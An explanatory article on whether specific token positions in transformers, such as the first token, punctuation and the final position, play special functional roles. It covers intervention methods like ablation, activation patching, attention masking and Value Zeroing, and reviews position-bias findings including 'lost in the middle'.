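# Whether specific token positions have special functional roles in transformer computation

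## What would it mean for a token position to have a special role?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, or token. It processes text as a sequence of token positions and applies the same learned calculation at each one. Researchers who study the internals of trained transformers have nevertheless reported that certain positions, such as the first one, those that hold punctuation, and the one just before the answer, seem to have special roles. Whether they do depends partly on which of several meanings of "special role" one uses.

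### How a transformer processes text

A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of rarer words or punctuation marks. All tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in Meta's Llama 2 and about 152,000 in Alibaba's Qwen 3, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026). The model then looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token.

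Each token position has its own running vector. The model is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes an update for every position and adds it to that position's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

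Each layer has two parts. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position and adds the result back at that same position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes this part as acting on "each position separately and identically".

The other part, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several units, or heads, that work in parallel. For each position a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, which encodes what information would be useful there; a key, which works as a label for what the position has to offer; and a value, which holds the content itself. To update position $t$, the head compares the query at $t$ with the key at each position $i$ that it may use, which gives a score $s_{ti}$. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

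$$a_{ti} = \frac{e^{s_{ti}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{tj}}}$$

The head averages the values with these weights and, after one more multiplication, adds the result to the residual stream at $t$.

In a standard transformer nothing else carries information sideways. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the point with a model that has no layers at all. Such a model can guess the next token only from the present one, so about the best it can do is to learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". (Some recent hybrid designs replace part of the attention with state-space layers, which, as *Sightline* (2026) points out, also move information across positions.)

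The sum in the formula stops at $t$ because of the causal mask, which lets a position read only from itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token during training instead of learning to predict it. The mask also saves a great deal of computation during generation. Since later text cannot change the keys and values at earlier positions, the model can store them in the KV cache, which is a new token's only access to the text before it. As Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, the model need not store the queries, because the output at step $t$ depends on the keys and values of every position up to $t$ but only on the query at $t$.

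*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that if a transformer has no signal about word order and no mask, shuffling its input shuffles its output in the same way. Each word would get the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". To supply information about order, Vaswani and colleagues added a different pattern of sines and cosines to the input vector at each position. Many current models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with their position, so that position affects an attention score through the distance between the two tokens.

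### Why symmetry is the starting assumption

A transformer's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, differ between layers and between heads, but within a layer the same weights act at every position. Mixture-of-experts models send different tokens through different blocks of feed-forward weights, but *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that they still use the same attention layers for all tokens. The rule that picks the block is also the same at every position. If a position does something unusual, the cause must therefore be in its inputs, which are the token, the position signal, and whatever attention brings in.

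One of two built-in exceptions is the first position, which can attend only to itself. Its attention formula has a single term, so the weight is exactly 1 whatever the query and key are, and Sun and colleagues show that attention there reduces to multiplication by a matrix that is the same for all prompts. Everything the model computes at the first position therefore depends only on the token there. Many models always put the same "beginning of sequence" (BOS) token in that position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, ran eight prompts through two such models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and found no variation at the first position in any layer they measured, while the second position did vary. A BOS position therefore cannot store anything about the prompt, and any role it has must be one that a constant can fill.

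The other exception is the last position. To choose the next token, the model converts the top layer's output vector at this position into a probability for each vocabulary entry. Every position produces a prediction this way, and all of them count during training. When the model generates text, however, only the last prediction matters, and information from earlier positions can influence it only through attention. A position loses this role as soon as the next token is added after it.

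### Four things "special position" can mean

For simplicity, we can treat each word and the full stop in the unfinished sentence "Ada Lovelace met Dr. Babbage in" as one token. Researchers usually count from 0, so "Ada" is at index 0, the full stop at index 4 and "in" at index 6.

Someone might claim that a fixed index, such as slot 4, is special whatever token it holds. In the example sentence, slot 4 holds the full stop, but adding "Yesterday" at the front would move "Dr" into that slot. Such claims make most sense when all the test sentences follow one template, because slot 4 then always corresponds to the same part of the template.

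A claim about a sequence boundary concerns the start or end of the row. After we add "Yesterday" at the start, "Ada" is no longer first, but "in" is still last, even though its index has risen to 7.

A special role can also be attributed to a kind of token, such as the full stop, wherever it appears. If full stops themselves have a special role, then one that ends an abbreviation, as in "Dr. Smith", should have it too. If it doesn't, the claim is about the ends of sentences rather than full stops.

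Finally, a position can have a role that the task sets. Because of the causal mask, the vector at "Ada" cannot contain anything about the word that follows, so "Lovelace", the last word of the name, is the earliest place where the model could work out which Ada this is. In "Augusta Ada King", "King" has this role, though it is a different word at a different index. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) build a method on roles of this kind in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. They label "war" as the Subject in a sentence about how long a war lasted, and in another example the two words "Black Plague" fill the same role.

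In ordinary prompts these meanings overlap. A BOS token at index 0 is a fixed index, a boundary and a kind of token, so separating them takes an experiment. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the BOS token to index 8, the attention sink (a position that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning) moved with it, although in the smallest Llama model a weaker sink remained at index 0.

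### What a claim of special role has to show

Here, a token position has a special role if its role is causal, differs in kind from the roles of other positions, and does so repeatably. A position can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others.

The causal criterion rules out much suggestive evidence. A position may attract heavy attention without affecting the answer, which Haklay and colleagues list among the weaknesses of circuits that researchers trace by eye from attention patterns. It may also contain information that the model never uses. A position meets the criterion only if intervening on it changes the output, and even then the change needs interpreting. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) measure a component's importance by how much the model's performance drops when the component is disabled. They point out that performance can drop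 because the intervention deletes information or because it inserts something misleading that disrupts the later layers. Only the drop caused by deleted information reflects what the component was contributing.

A difference in kind is harder to define. An example would be a full stop whose vector holds the gist of the preceding clause, while the vectors of the words around it mostly hold information about those words. Intervening on each position in turn gives a position profile, a list of effects that could be flat (uniform dependence) or steeply peaked, but a peak alone doesn't establish a difference in kind. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports estimates, position by position, of how much the connections inside five models contributed to the output, and 64–74% of the total fell on the last position, which produces the prediction. This concentration is roughly what one would expect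 from the way the last position works, and by itself it is only a difference in amount.

An effect should also repeat across prompts, because a striking result in a single prompt may be an accident of that prompt. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that a claim can pass several other tests and still fail this one. The study concerns attention heads, but the same logic applies to positions. On sums with clock times, disabling five selected heads in a Qwen model lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, against at most 0.486 for other types of question. Restoring the leading head's normal activity over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results suggest that the head handles time arithmetic, but copying its state between prompts did not transfer the operation. When Quirke copied the state from an addition prompt into a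 subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the copied state came from a prompt with the same operation as the target. The copied state transferred something about the prompt in general, not the instruction to add.

Transfer is probably too strict a test to apply to every role, though. A BOS vector is the same in every prompt, so transplanting it from one to another changes nothing, yet the position could still serve the same necessary function in each. The effect of the intervention should repeat across prompts. Whether the contents transfer is a separate question, which matters when someone claims that a position stores a particular piece of information.

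### The case that content and distance explain everything

Someone could accept every measurement of this sort and still deny that positions have roles. On this view, what happens at a position follows from the token there, the tokens around it and the distances between them. Full stops would behave alike because they start from the same token embedding, and recent tokens would matter more because they are close.

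Rotary encoding gives the view a mathematical basis. For a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$, the score is proportional to $q^\top R(n-m)\,k$, where $R$ is a rotation that depends only on the difference between the positions. A token at position 50 should then behave like the same token at position 100, given the same surroundings. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) describes this as a symmetry, since with relative encoding, shifting the whole input only shifts the output of self-attention.

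The causal mask makes positions unequal, because the sum in the attention formula has more terms for later positions. If all scores were equal, index 0 would give its whole weight to itself, while index 9 would give a tenth of its weight to each of ten positions. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much of the variation in attention scores absolute position explains beyond what distance explains. In Llama-3.2-3B, this extra share was 0.296 for the first five positions, 0.032 for positions 12 to 24, and 0.003 beyond position 200. With the mask switched off, the average extra share fell to between 9% and 35% of its former value in the three models they tested. So the idea that attention scores depend only on content and distance looks nearly right in the middle of a long text and wrong near the start. They did not establish how much this dependence on absolute position affects the model's output.

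The rival view is harder to refute when the claims are about punctuation and task roles, because a full stop and a surname are both content. If "Lovelace" does its job because it is a surname that follows "Ada", a defender of the rival view can agree. Part of this dispute is verbal, but there is also a substantive question about whether the vector at a position serves a function that has little to do with the token there. Elhage and colleagues believe that residual streams often reserve space for information about other tokens, which makes this at least possible. If that space is used in the same way at the same sort of position across texts, then naming the role helps us predict something that isn't obvious from a list of tokens and distances.

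### Why the answer matters for reading a model

To explain how a model performs a task, researchers often look for a circuit, the smallest set of internal connections that suffices for it. Automatic methods commonly give each connection one score for the whole text, pooling its effects across positions. Haklay and colleagues identify two problems with this pooling. A connection that helps at one position and hurts at another may be missed because its effects cancel out, and a connection with slight effects at many positions can outrank one that is decisive at a single position. They tested for cancellation in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". Among the top 1% of connections, 17.1% differed between a ranking that allowed cancellation and one that prevented it, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by the same method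 on different samples of the data.

On another task, completing a year in a sentence about a war, circuits that distinguished positions reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits that pooled them, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Pooling keeps the analysis simple and would lose little if positions had no distinct roles, but when they do, a pooled circuit can include the right connection without specifying the positions where it matters.

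## How do researchers test whether a position matters?

To show that a position has a causal role, researchers change something about it and compare the model's output with and without the change. They can edit the text, overwrite the vector that the model computes at the position, or block other positions from attending to it. These interventions test different things, and each can also disrupt the model in ways largely unrelated to what the position contributes.

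Most researchers test whether a position is either necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. A position is necessary if removing its information destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if keeping only its information preserves the behaviour. A position can be one without the other. For example, both numbers in a sum are necessary for the answer, but neither is sufficient.

### Editing the text

The simplest test is to delete a token and run the model again. If the behaviour still occurs, the token was not necessary for it. If it doesn't, the reason is less clear, because deletion also shifts every later token one position to the left and changes the vectors of those that would have attended to the deleted token.

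Zhou, Zhou and colleagues separated these effects in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026). They gave models a list of facts followed by updates. In one example, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics. An update then changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. One question was who employed the creator according to the earlier records. When the researchers hid the outdated record from the question but left the rest of the KV cache unchanged, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered 82.3% of such questions correctly. Shifting the later tokens to close the gap left by the hidden record barely changed the score, to 82.2%. Recomputing the later positions without the outdated record, while keeping every token in its original slot, cut it to 44.8%.

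The shift itself did almost no harm, and the damage came from removing information that later positions had already picked up from the record. Two smaller models showed the same pattern. A shift may matter more near the start of a text, where Ruscio and colleagues found that attention scores depend more on absolute position.

Replacing a token with another single token avoids the shift, but the result depends on the replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Alice" tests whether the model uses the repeated name to single out Mary, because no name then occurs twice. Changing "Mary" to "Alice" keeps the repetition but makes "Alice" the right answer, so it tests where the model represents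 the name.

### Overwriting the vector at a position

An edit to the text affects a position in every layer, so to test the position at a particular depth, researchers overwrite its residual stream vector at one layer and run the rest of the model as usual. Zero ablation replaces the vector with zeros, mean ablation with the average vector over many prompts, and resample ablation with the vector from another prompt chosen at random. All three test whether the information in the vector is necessary from that layer onwards, but they can miss information that has already been copied to later positions in lower layers.

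The risk of inserting misleading information depends on the replacement vector. Zero has no special meaning inside a transformer, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, so a vector of zeros may be unlike anything that later layers received in training. An average is usually closer to the vectors the model normally produces, though the average of many vectors may not resemble any of them. A vector resampled from another prompt is realistic on its own but may conflict with the rest of the current prompt.

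Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to reduce this risk. They replace the vector with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M(x;a)$ is its output when the constant $a$ replaces the vector, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two outputs differ. The researchers start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, the same method of small corrections that trains the model. The resulting $a^*$ is the same for every prompt, so it removes as much information about the particular prompt as zero or the mean does. If zero ablation does more damage than optimal ablation, the excess must come from the misleading content of the zeros.

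Li and Janson found a large excess when they ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. They tested components rather than positions, so the percentages may differ for positions, but the results suggest that zero ablation can greatly overstate how much the model relies on something. Optimal ablation can overstate it too, because even the best constant may give the model false information.

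A single constant is also awkward for a position, since a good stand-in depends on which token is there. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, proposed context-aware mean ablation, which averages only over prompts that have the same token at the same position:

$$\tilde{x}_t^{(\ell)} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)}\big[h_t^{(\ell)}(x')\big]$$

In this formula, $h_t^{(\ell)}(x')$ is the vector at position $t$ after $\ell$ layers when the model reads prompt $x'$. For the "20" in "42 + 20 - 15", the replacement is the average vector at "20" over prompts of the form "A + 20 - C". This average still represents the number 20 and the fact that the prompt is arithmetic, but no longer anything about the 42. The original vector had no information about the 15 either, because the causal mask blocks information from later tokens. The method thus tests whether a position needs to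 have gathered specific information from other positions by layer $\ell$.

Mamidanna and colleagues compared context-aware mean ablation with four simpler replacements, such as the raw token embedding or a vector computed with no context except the BOS token. The model got none of the sums right with any of the four, but it still added three numbers almost perfectly with context-aware mean ablation over about half the layers. A researcher who had tried only the simpler methods might have concluded that positions must exchange information early for the model to add correctly. Context-aware mean ablation requires a set of prompts that share a template, and it doesn't remove information that the template fixes.

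### Blocking attention

Attention masking stops chosen later positions from attending to a given position, without changing the vector at that position. The researcher sets the attention scores between them to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. A mask can cover one layer or all of them, and one later position or all of them, so it can test whether the model depends on one position attending directly to another, and at which layers.

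Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small ten-layer transformers to take a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and output the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$. The models answered 99.83% of new problems correctly. When the researchers blocked the output positions from reading the token position containing $D$ in every layer, accuracy fell to 32.06%. When they blocked only the last six layers, accuracy was 99.75%. The models therefore needed to read $D$, but had finished doing so by the fourth layer.

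Researchers can also use masks to test whether a few routes between positions are sufficient for a task, by keeping those routes open and blocking the rest. Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of routes that would support the task they studied. With 28% of the possible routes open in at least some layers, the models still answered 93.40% of the problems correctly.

Masking a position increases the weights on the others, because softmax makes the remaining weights add up to one. Suppose a head gives three positions weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and for simplicity the values at those positions are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. The head's normal output is $0.7 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.4$. If we mask the first position, the other two weights grow to $0.2/0.3 \approx 0.67$ and $0.1/0.3 \approx 0.33$, and the output becomes about 1.33. The output more than triples even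 though the masked position contributed nothing to it. If the model's answer gets worse, the cause is the larger weights on the other positions rather than lost information.

A better test in such cases leaves the weights alone and sets the value vector at the position to zero. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced this method, called Value Zeroing. In the example, Value Zeroing leaves the output at 0.4, which correctly shows that the first position added nothing. The paper also tested the method on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, using sentences in which one known word determines the right grammatical form. Value Zeroing identified that word better than the other methods tested, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

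If position $b$ has weight $a_b$ and value $v_b$, and $\bar{v}$ is the weighted average of the other values, then masking changes the head's output by $a_b(\bar{v} - v_b)$ and Value Zeroing changes it by $-a_b v_b$. Masking changes the output less when $v_b$ is similar to the other values, because the remaining weights are scaled up and those values make up for the missing one. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) likewise finds that rescaling the remaining weights can either reduce or increase the error.

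The difference matters most at the BOS position, which is often an attention sink. Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking attention to BOS severely reduced performance, and they let the model attend to it in all their other experiments. The BOS vector is the same for every prompt, so blocking it could not have removed any information about the sum. Performance may have dropped because blocking amplified the contributions from the remaining positions, or because the model lost a constant that it normally receives.

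A missing constant can be a problem for Value Zeroing too. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that controls a robot in simulated household tasks. They measured how far each intervention on the BOS position moved the planned actions. The median deviation was 0.036 with a mask and 0.238 with the value set to zero, but only 0.003 when they swapped in the BOS value from a different scene. Zeroing therefore removed almost the same thing in every scene. With it removed, the robot succeeded in 140 of 250 trials instead of 107, though the gain was smaller in a repeat. A large effect shows that the model responds to what is at a position, but the response may not be useful.

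### Copying states from another prompt

Activation patching replaces a vector with one from a closely matched prompt, to change as little as possible apart from the fact of interest. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, we run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal vectors. We then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite the vector at one position and layer with the saved one, and measure how far the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. Because both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, the patch preserves that shared information and shows where the model stores information about which landmark it is. An ablation at the same position could remove both kinds of information.

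Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the shift using logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and in particular the difference between the logits of the two answers. Probabilities can be misleading because adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

The direction of copying determines what the test shows. Suppose we want to explain the answer "Rome", so the Colosseum prompt is clean and the Louvre prompt is corrupted. Copying a corrupted vector into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the original vector was necessary, because replacing a necessary vector breaks the answer. Copying a clean vector into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the answer.

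Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts consist of random words, noising the embedding of either word breaks the prediction, so both are necessary. Denoising only one embedding doesn't restore the prediction, because the other is still wrong. Denoising the neuron's output does restore it, because the neuron received both words in the clean run.

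A vector in a late layer can look sufficient simply because all the relevant information has already reached it. The extreme case is the last position in the top layer. The model computes its prediction from the vector there, so patching that vector restores the whole clean prediction on any task.

A KV cache transplant is narrower than a residual stream patch. It copies only a position's keys and values from a donor prompt, so it changes what later positions read there but leaves the residual stream vector at that position unchanged. If the model then gives the donor prompt's answer, the copied keys and values were sufficient to switch the answer.

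Darade and Thorat used a test of this kind to show that the model's answer depended on the value of $D$ carried at the position of $D$, and not on the quotient $N/B^D$. A linear formula could recover the quotient almost perfectly from the vector at that position, but the model made no use of it. The researchers copied keys and values from donor prompts that differed in only one of $N$, $B$ and $D$. The answer switched to the donor's in 99.84% of cases when $D$ differed, and never changed when $N$ or $B$ did.

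Researchers can also transplant the keys and values separately. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studied an intervention that left the first digit of a model's answer unchanged but altered how the answer continued. Transplanting all the affected keys and values at a single position reproduced the new continuation exactly. The values alone produced about 54% of the change and the keys alone about 14%, so part of the change seems to require both.

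All these methods work best when the two prompts match position by position, but Li and Janson warn that suitable pairs may be hard or impossible to construct for some tasks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often produce internal states unlike those in normal use, including patching, even though it copies from a real prompt. A patch can also succeed through a normally dormant pathway, although researchers dispute how common this is, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). A claim about a position is stronger if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it and both results hold on new prompts.

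### From single effects to a position profile

To write the position profile as a formula, let $m(x)$ be the model's score on prompt $x$, such as the logit difference between two answers, and let $m_i(x)$ be the score after an intervention on position $i$. The effect at position $i$ and the profile are then

$$e_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[m(x) - m_i(x)\big], \qquad \text{profile} = (e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n).$$

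To express how concentrated the profile is, we can divide the size of each effect by the total, so that the results add up to one, and compute the effective number of positions:

$$s_i = \frac{|e_i|}{\sum_j |e_j|}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) similarly scales Value Zeroing scores to sum to one for each text. If three positions have effects of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, their squares sum to 0.815, so the effective number is 1/0.815, or about 1.2. Ten equal effects give 10. The measure ranges from 1, when a single position has all the effect, to $n$, when all $n$ positions have equal effects.

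Measurement noise raises the effective number. If one position has an effect of 0.9 and 90 others have no real effect but each register 0.01 by chance, the effective number is about 4 instead of 1. Averaging over prompts can also raise it. If each of ten prompts depends on a different single position, every prompt has an effective number of 1, but the averaged profile has an effective number of 10. It therefore makes sense to average only when position $i$ has the same role in every prompt, and otherwise to compute the number for each prompt separately.

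Redundancy is harder to deal with. If a prompt states a fact twice and the model can use either copy, removing one changes nothing. Each position then has a measured effect near zero, even though removing both would destroy the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a partial version of this among attention heads. When researchers disable a head that supplies the name "Mary", backup heads take over some of its work. In one study, the backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so the test showed only about 30% of the original head's contribution.

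Small, equal effects across positions can therefore mean that no position matters much or that several positions hold copies of the same fact. Denoising can help distinguish these cases, since restoring any one copy should be enough to recover the answer. Removing positions in groups also helps, but 20 positions form more than a million groups, so researchers have to choose which ones to test.

Necessity can distort the shares in the other direction. If an answer needs two numbers, removing either one may destroy it completely, in which case the two effects add up to twice the total loss. The $s_i$ therefore describe how sensitive the output is to each position, not each position's share of the computation.

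### Checking the method itself

One safeguard is to repeat the intervention on positions that should not matter, or should matter differently. Zhou and colleagues compared masking each record with masking the same number of tokens in a neutral note. Zheng and colleagues made a similar comparison in their robot model, which plans 50 actions at a time. The first and last actions draw slightly more attention than average. Replacing the values at both of these positions with values from another scene lowered the success rate by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the scene. The same replacement at two ordinary positions near the start of the plan lowered it by 28.4 points. The comparison is slightly unfair because the robot carries out only the first five actions before it plans again, so it never performs the last one.

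A positive control, a model in which the right answer is known in advance, is also useful. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, trained a transformer with one layer and one head to add up the first three of ten random inputs. After training, its error was close to zero, and the position that produces the output gave a weight of one third to each of the first three inputs and none to the other seven. The weights stayed the same whatever the inputs were. Because the inputs are random, only their position distinguishes the first three from the rest, so this is a clear case of a role that belongs to a fixed index.

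Attention weights are a good guide here only because the model has a single layer and a single head. Yu and colleagues did not run the interventions described above on it, but the expected results are easy to calculate for an idealised version that multiplies the weighted average by three. Value Zeroing sets the value at the first position to zero, which removes $x_1$ from the sum and changes nothing else. Masking that position also raises the other two weights to one half, so the output becomes $1.5(x_2 + x_3)$. For independent random inputs centred on zero with equal variance, the average squared change is then 50% larger than with Value Zeroing. Both methods give three equal effects and seven zeros, so the effective number is 3 either way, but masking exaggerates the contribution of each of the three positions.

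## How unevenly does a model depend on the positions in ordinary text?

On ordinary text, trained models usually depend most on the last few tokens, and often somewhat more on the first few than on those in the middle. This pattern varies with the model and the task, and part of it comes from the transformer architecture. Uneven dependence alone doesn't show that any position has a special role.

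### Separating position from wording

Different kinds of words tend to occur in different positions. Many sentences start with "The", for example, so a large effect at the first position could come from the word rather than the position. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) separated the two by sliding a ten-word window along each text, one word at a time, and giving the model only the words in the window. Each word enters the window in the tenth position, then moves to the ninth, and so on to the first. The researchers left out words near the ends of the text that did not pass through all ten positions, so every position held the same set of words. Averaging over those words gave a profile of the effect of position alone.

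To measure influence they used layer conductance, which scales the input embeddings up gradually from zero to their real values. It adds up how much of the resulting change in the prediction passes through the vector at each position $s$ in layer $\ell$:

$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_{d} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}} \, \frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial \alpha} \, d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the logit of the predicted token, $h_{\ell,s,d}$ is the $d$-th number in the vector, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (zero embeddings) to 1 (the real input). This estimate comes from the model's sensitivity to its input, so it is weaker evidence of a causal role than ablation or patching.

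Rahimi and colleagues applied the method to four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, on eight texts that included spoken stories, Wikipedia articles and scientific abstracts. If all ten positions mattered equally, the last two words would have 20% of the influence. They had about 30–40% in the early layers, and their share grew with depth until the last position had almost all the influence in the final layer. This recency bias was stronger for function words such as "the" than for content words. The first two words had more than 25% of the influence in the early layers of Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo, but this primacy bias faded in later layers, and it was weak in all layers of Phi-2. Windows of 50 words showed a similar pattern, with a clearer dip in the middle.

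Dependence on recent positions grows with depth, but by the later layers attention has already copied information from earlier words to the last position, so this growth doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies less on those words. The early layers, where less mixing has taken place, better indicate which words the model relies on, and there the dependence is spread much more evenly across positions.

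The profiles hardly changed from one text to another. They also hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the words of one story at random, with average correlations above 0.99 in every layer. This is good evidence that the overall shape doesn't depend on grammar or meaning. It is weaker evidence about the details, because a single tall peak can dominate a correlation. Suppose two profiles both give 60% of the influence to the last of ten positions. The other positions get 4% each, except that one profile gives 8% to the first position and the other gives 8% to the ninth. Their correlation is 0.994, although only one of them has any primacy bias.

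### Why the two ends can have more influence

The causal mask alone can favour early tokens. Suppose each of three positions divides its attention equally among itself and the positions before it. After one layer, each token supplies a third of the vector at the last position. In the second layer, the last position averages vectors that already favour the first token, which supplies all of the vector at the first position and half of the vector at the second. The three tokens' shares of the last position are then 61%, 28% and 11%. The first token has the largest share because it has more routes to the last position, even though it is no more relevant than the others.

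In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a causal transformer made only of attention layers, with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Real models with dozens of layers don't behave like this.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain the difference mainly by the residual stream, which keeps some of the influence where it was. They describe layer $t$, and then the whole stack of $T$ layers, as

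$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}, \qquad P = R^{(T)} R^{(T-1)} \cdots R^{(1)}$$

The matrix $A^{(t)}$ gives the share each position takes from every other position through attention, and the identity matrix $I$ leaves each position as it was. The number $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the attention update relative to what was already there. The last row of $P$ is the predicted profile for the position that produces the next token.

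A smaller $\lambda_t$ shifts influence towards recent tokens, because the last position keeps more of its own content. A position signal that favours nearby tokens has the same effect, while the mask shifts influence towards early tokens. In the three-token example, setting $\lambda_t$ to one half gives a U-shape after two layers, with shares of 32%, 24% and 44%. But after ten such layers the first token would have about 90%, so the prediction for a deep model depends heavily on $\lambda_t$. The theory also allows shapes other than a U. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-position example that satisfies their assumptions and gives 84% of the influence to the middle position.

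They tested the theory on ten models and three collections of text, 30 settings in all, with sequences of 256 tokens. For each layer, they estimated $\lambda_t$ from the sizes of the attention update and the residual stream. They compared the predicted profile of influence across positions with a measured one. The measured profile shows how strongly small changes in each token's embedding affect the probability of the predicted token. The gap between two profiles is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the sequence length. It averaged 0.09, or about 23 tokens, compared with 0.62 for attention alone and 0.60 when $\lambda_t$ was fixed at one half.

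In one further check, the researchers set each token's embedding to zero in turn and recorded the change in the prediction's logit. The average gap was 0.10. In another, they made every attention update 20% weaker or stronger in six of the models. The theory correctly predicted whether influence would rise or fall at each end of the text in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The measured changes were generally smaller than predicted.

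The models differ in how much of this is due to the architecture. Five of them use ALiBi, a position signal that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Herasimchyk and colleagues could remove all content from $A^{(t)}$ for these models and still predict the profile from the mask, the distance penalty and the measured $\lambda_t$. The other five use rotary encoding, where removing the content would also remove the position signal, so for these they used attention weights and value vectors averaged over real text. The good fit for the rotary models supports the account of how influence builds up across layers, but training may have shaped the attention patterns used in the prediction.

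### Are models still lost in the middle?

The U-shape became well known through a 2023 question-answering study by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that models did well when the answer was near either end and poorly when it was in the centre, an effect called "lost in the middle". *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reanalysed some of the released data for one model. When the answer was in the first document, accuracy barely changed as the set grew from 10 to 30 documents, so in that sample the answer's position mattered more than the amount of text.

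Some later models don't have this weakness on simple lookups. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* found no sign of it when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions, even with inputs close to the maximum length. Dilmegani (2026), in *VELC-Bench*, asked models to check a financial figure against a long text. With a million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right 85% of the time when the figure was near the beginning, 97% in the middle and 82% near the end. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 85%, 21% and 70%. Each model answered only 100 questions, so GPT-5.5's advantage in the middle may be chance, but Qwen's drop is too large to be chance.

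Other recent models still do worst on information in the middle of much shorter texts. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a restricted set of outputs, on questions about facts scattered through 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of text. All three were least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle. The effect of position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark in several languages, models did worst in the middle on questions about words and paragraphs, but most did best there when choosing a missing sentence. The paper attributes the missing-sentence result to superficial clues in the surrounding text.

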